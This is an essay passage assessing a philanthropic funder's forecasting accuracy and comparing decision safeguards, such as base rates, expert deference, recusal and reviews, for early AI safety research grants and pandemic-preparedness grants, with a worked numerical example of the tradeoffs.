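The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, which is what a forecaster would get by giving each event either a 68% or a 32% chance, if the events in each group happened at those rates.

The staff's probabilities were mostly about right, but the staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight. Staff usually made their forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also generally scored their own forecasts, and had left 487 unscored after the due date.

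These results support trusting the staff when they say a grantee has a 60% chance of hiring analysts on time. They don't show whether the grantee does any good, since an AI laboratory can meet every milestone and still make the race more dangerous. Nearly half of the forecasts covered two years or less. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past forecasts covering ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to score.

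### Which safeguards would have said no?

The table applies the main safeguards to both bets, using what people knew when they made them.

| Safeguard | AI safety research before 2015 | Johns Hopkins grants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that the work will succeed | Stops it | Stops them |
| Base rates | Stop it | Let them through |
| Deferring to experts | Stops it | Lets them through |
| Agreement among informed people | Stops it | Lets them through |
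| A line for other people's reactions | Allows research, but questions publicity | Lets them through |
| Ban on deception | Lets it through | Lets them through |
| Recusal | Lets it through | Lets them through |
| Dated public reviews | Let it through | Let them through |
| Several independent donors | Lets it through | Calls for a smaller share from one donor |

Base rates supported the pandemic grants because the world had seen four influenza pandemics in the previous hundred years, which implies about a one-in-three chance of another within a decade. Nobody had a comparable record for machines more capable than people, and a funder who required one would have treated the lack of precedent as a reason to do nothing.

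Karnofsky's objection to conflict rules applies to a rule that stops friends from giving advice. Recusal can be narrower, and could have let his friends argue that AI was dangerous while someone else approved their grants or sat on OpenAI's board.

Reviews can cause false alarms if they demand results too soon. Open Philanthropy might have ended its grants to the center just before COVID if it had promised in 2017 to stop them unless the center clearly changed policy within three years. A review that only required the staff to publish their reasons for continuing would have avoided this. The staff could also have included forecasts of near-term milestones, which their record shows they can predict reasonably well.

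The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how much harm the bad bets do. Suppose 100 projects cost 1 unit each. Three succeed and do 100 units of good each, ten do harm, and the other 87 achieve nothing. A strict rule, such as requiring expert agreement, rejects two of the three successes, nine of the ten harmful projects and 58 of the 87 that achieve nothing. A narrow rule, such as recusal, rejects five of the harmful projects and nothing else.

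| Rule | Net good if each harmful project does 10 units of harm | Net good if each does 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +100 | −300 |
| Strict | +59 | +19 |
| Narrow | +155 | −45 |

With these invented numbers, the strict rule becomes the best choice once a harmful project does more than 34 units of harm, about a third of the good a success does. Karnofsky's argument against strict rules is therefore strong for a think tank, where failure mostly wastes money, but much weaker for an AI laboratory, where failure could do as much harm as success does good.
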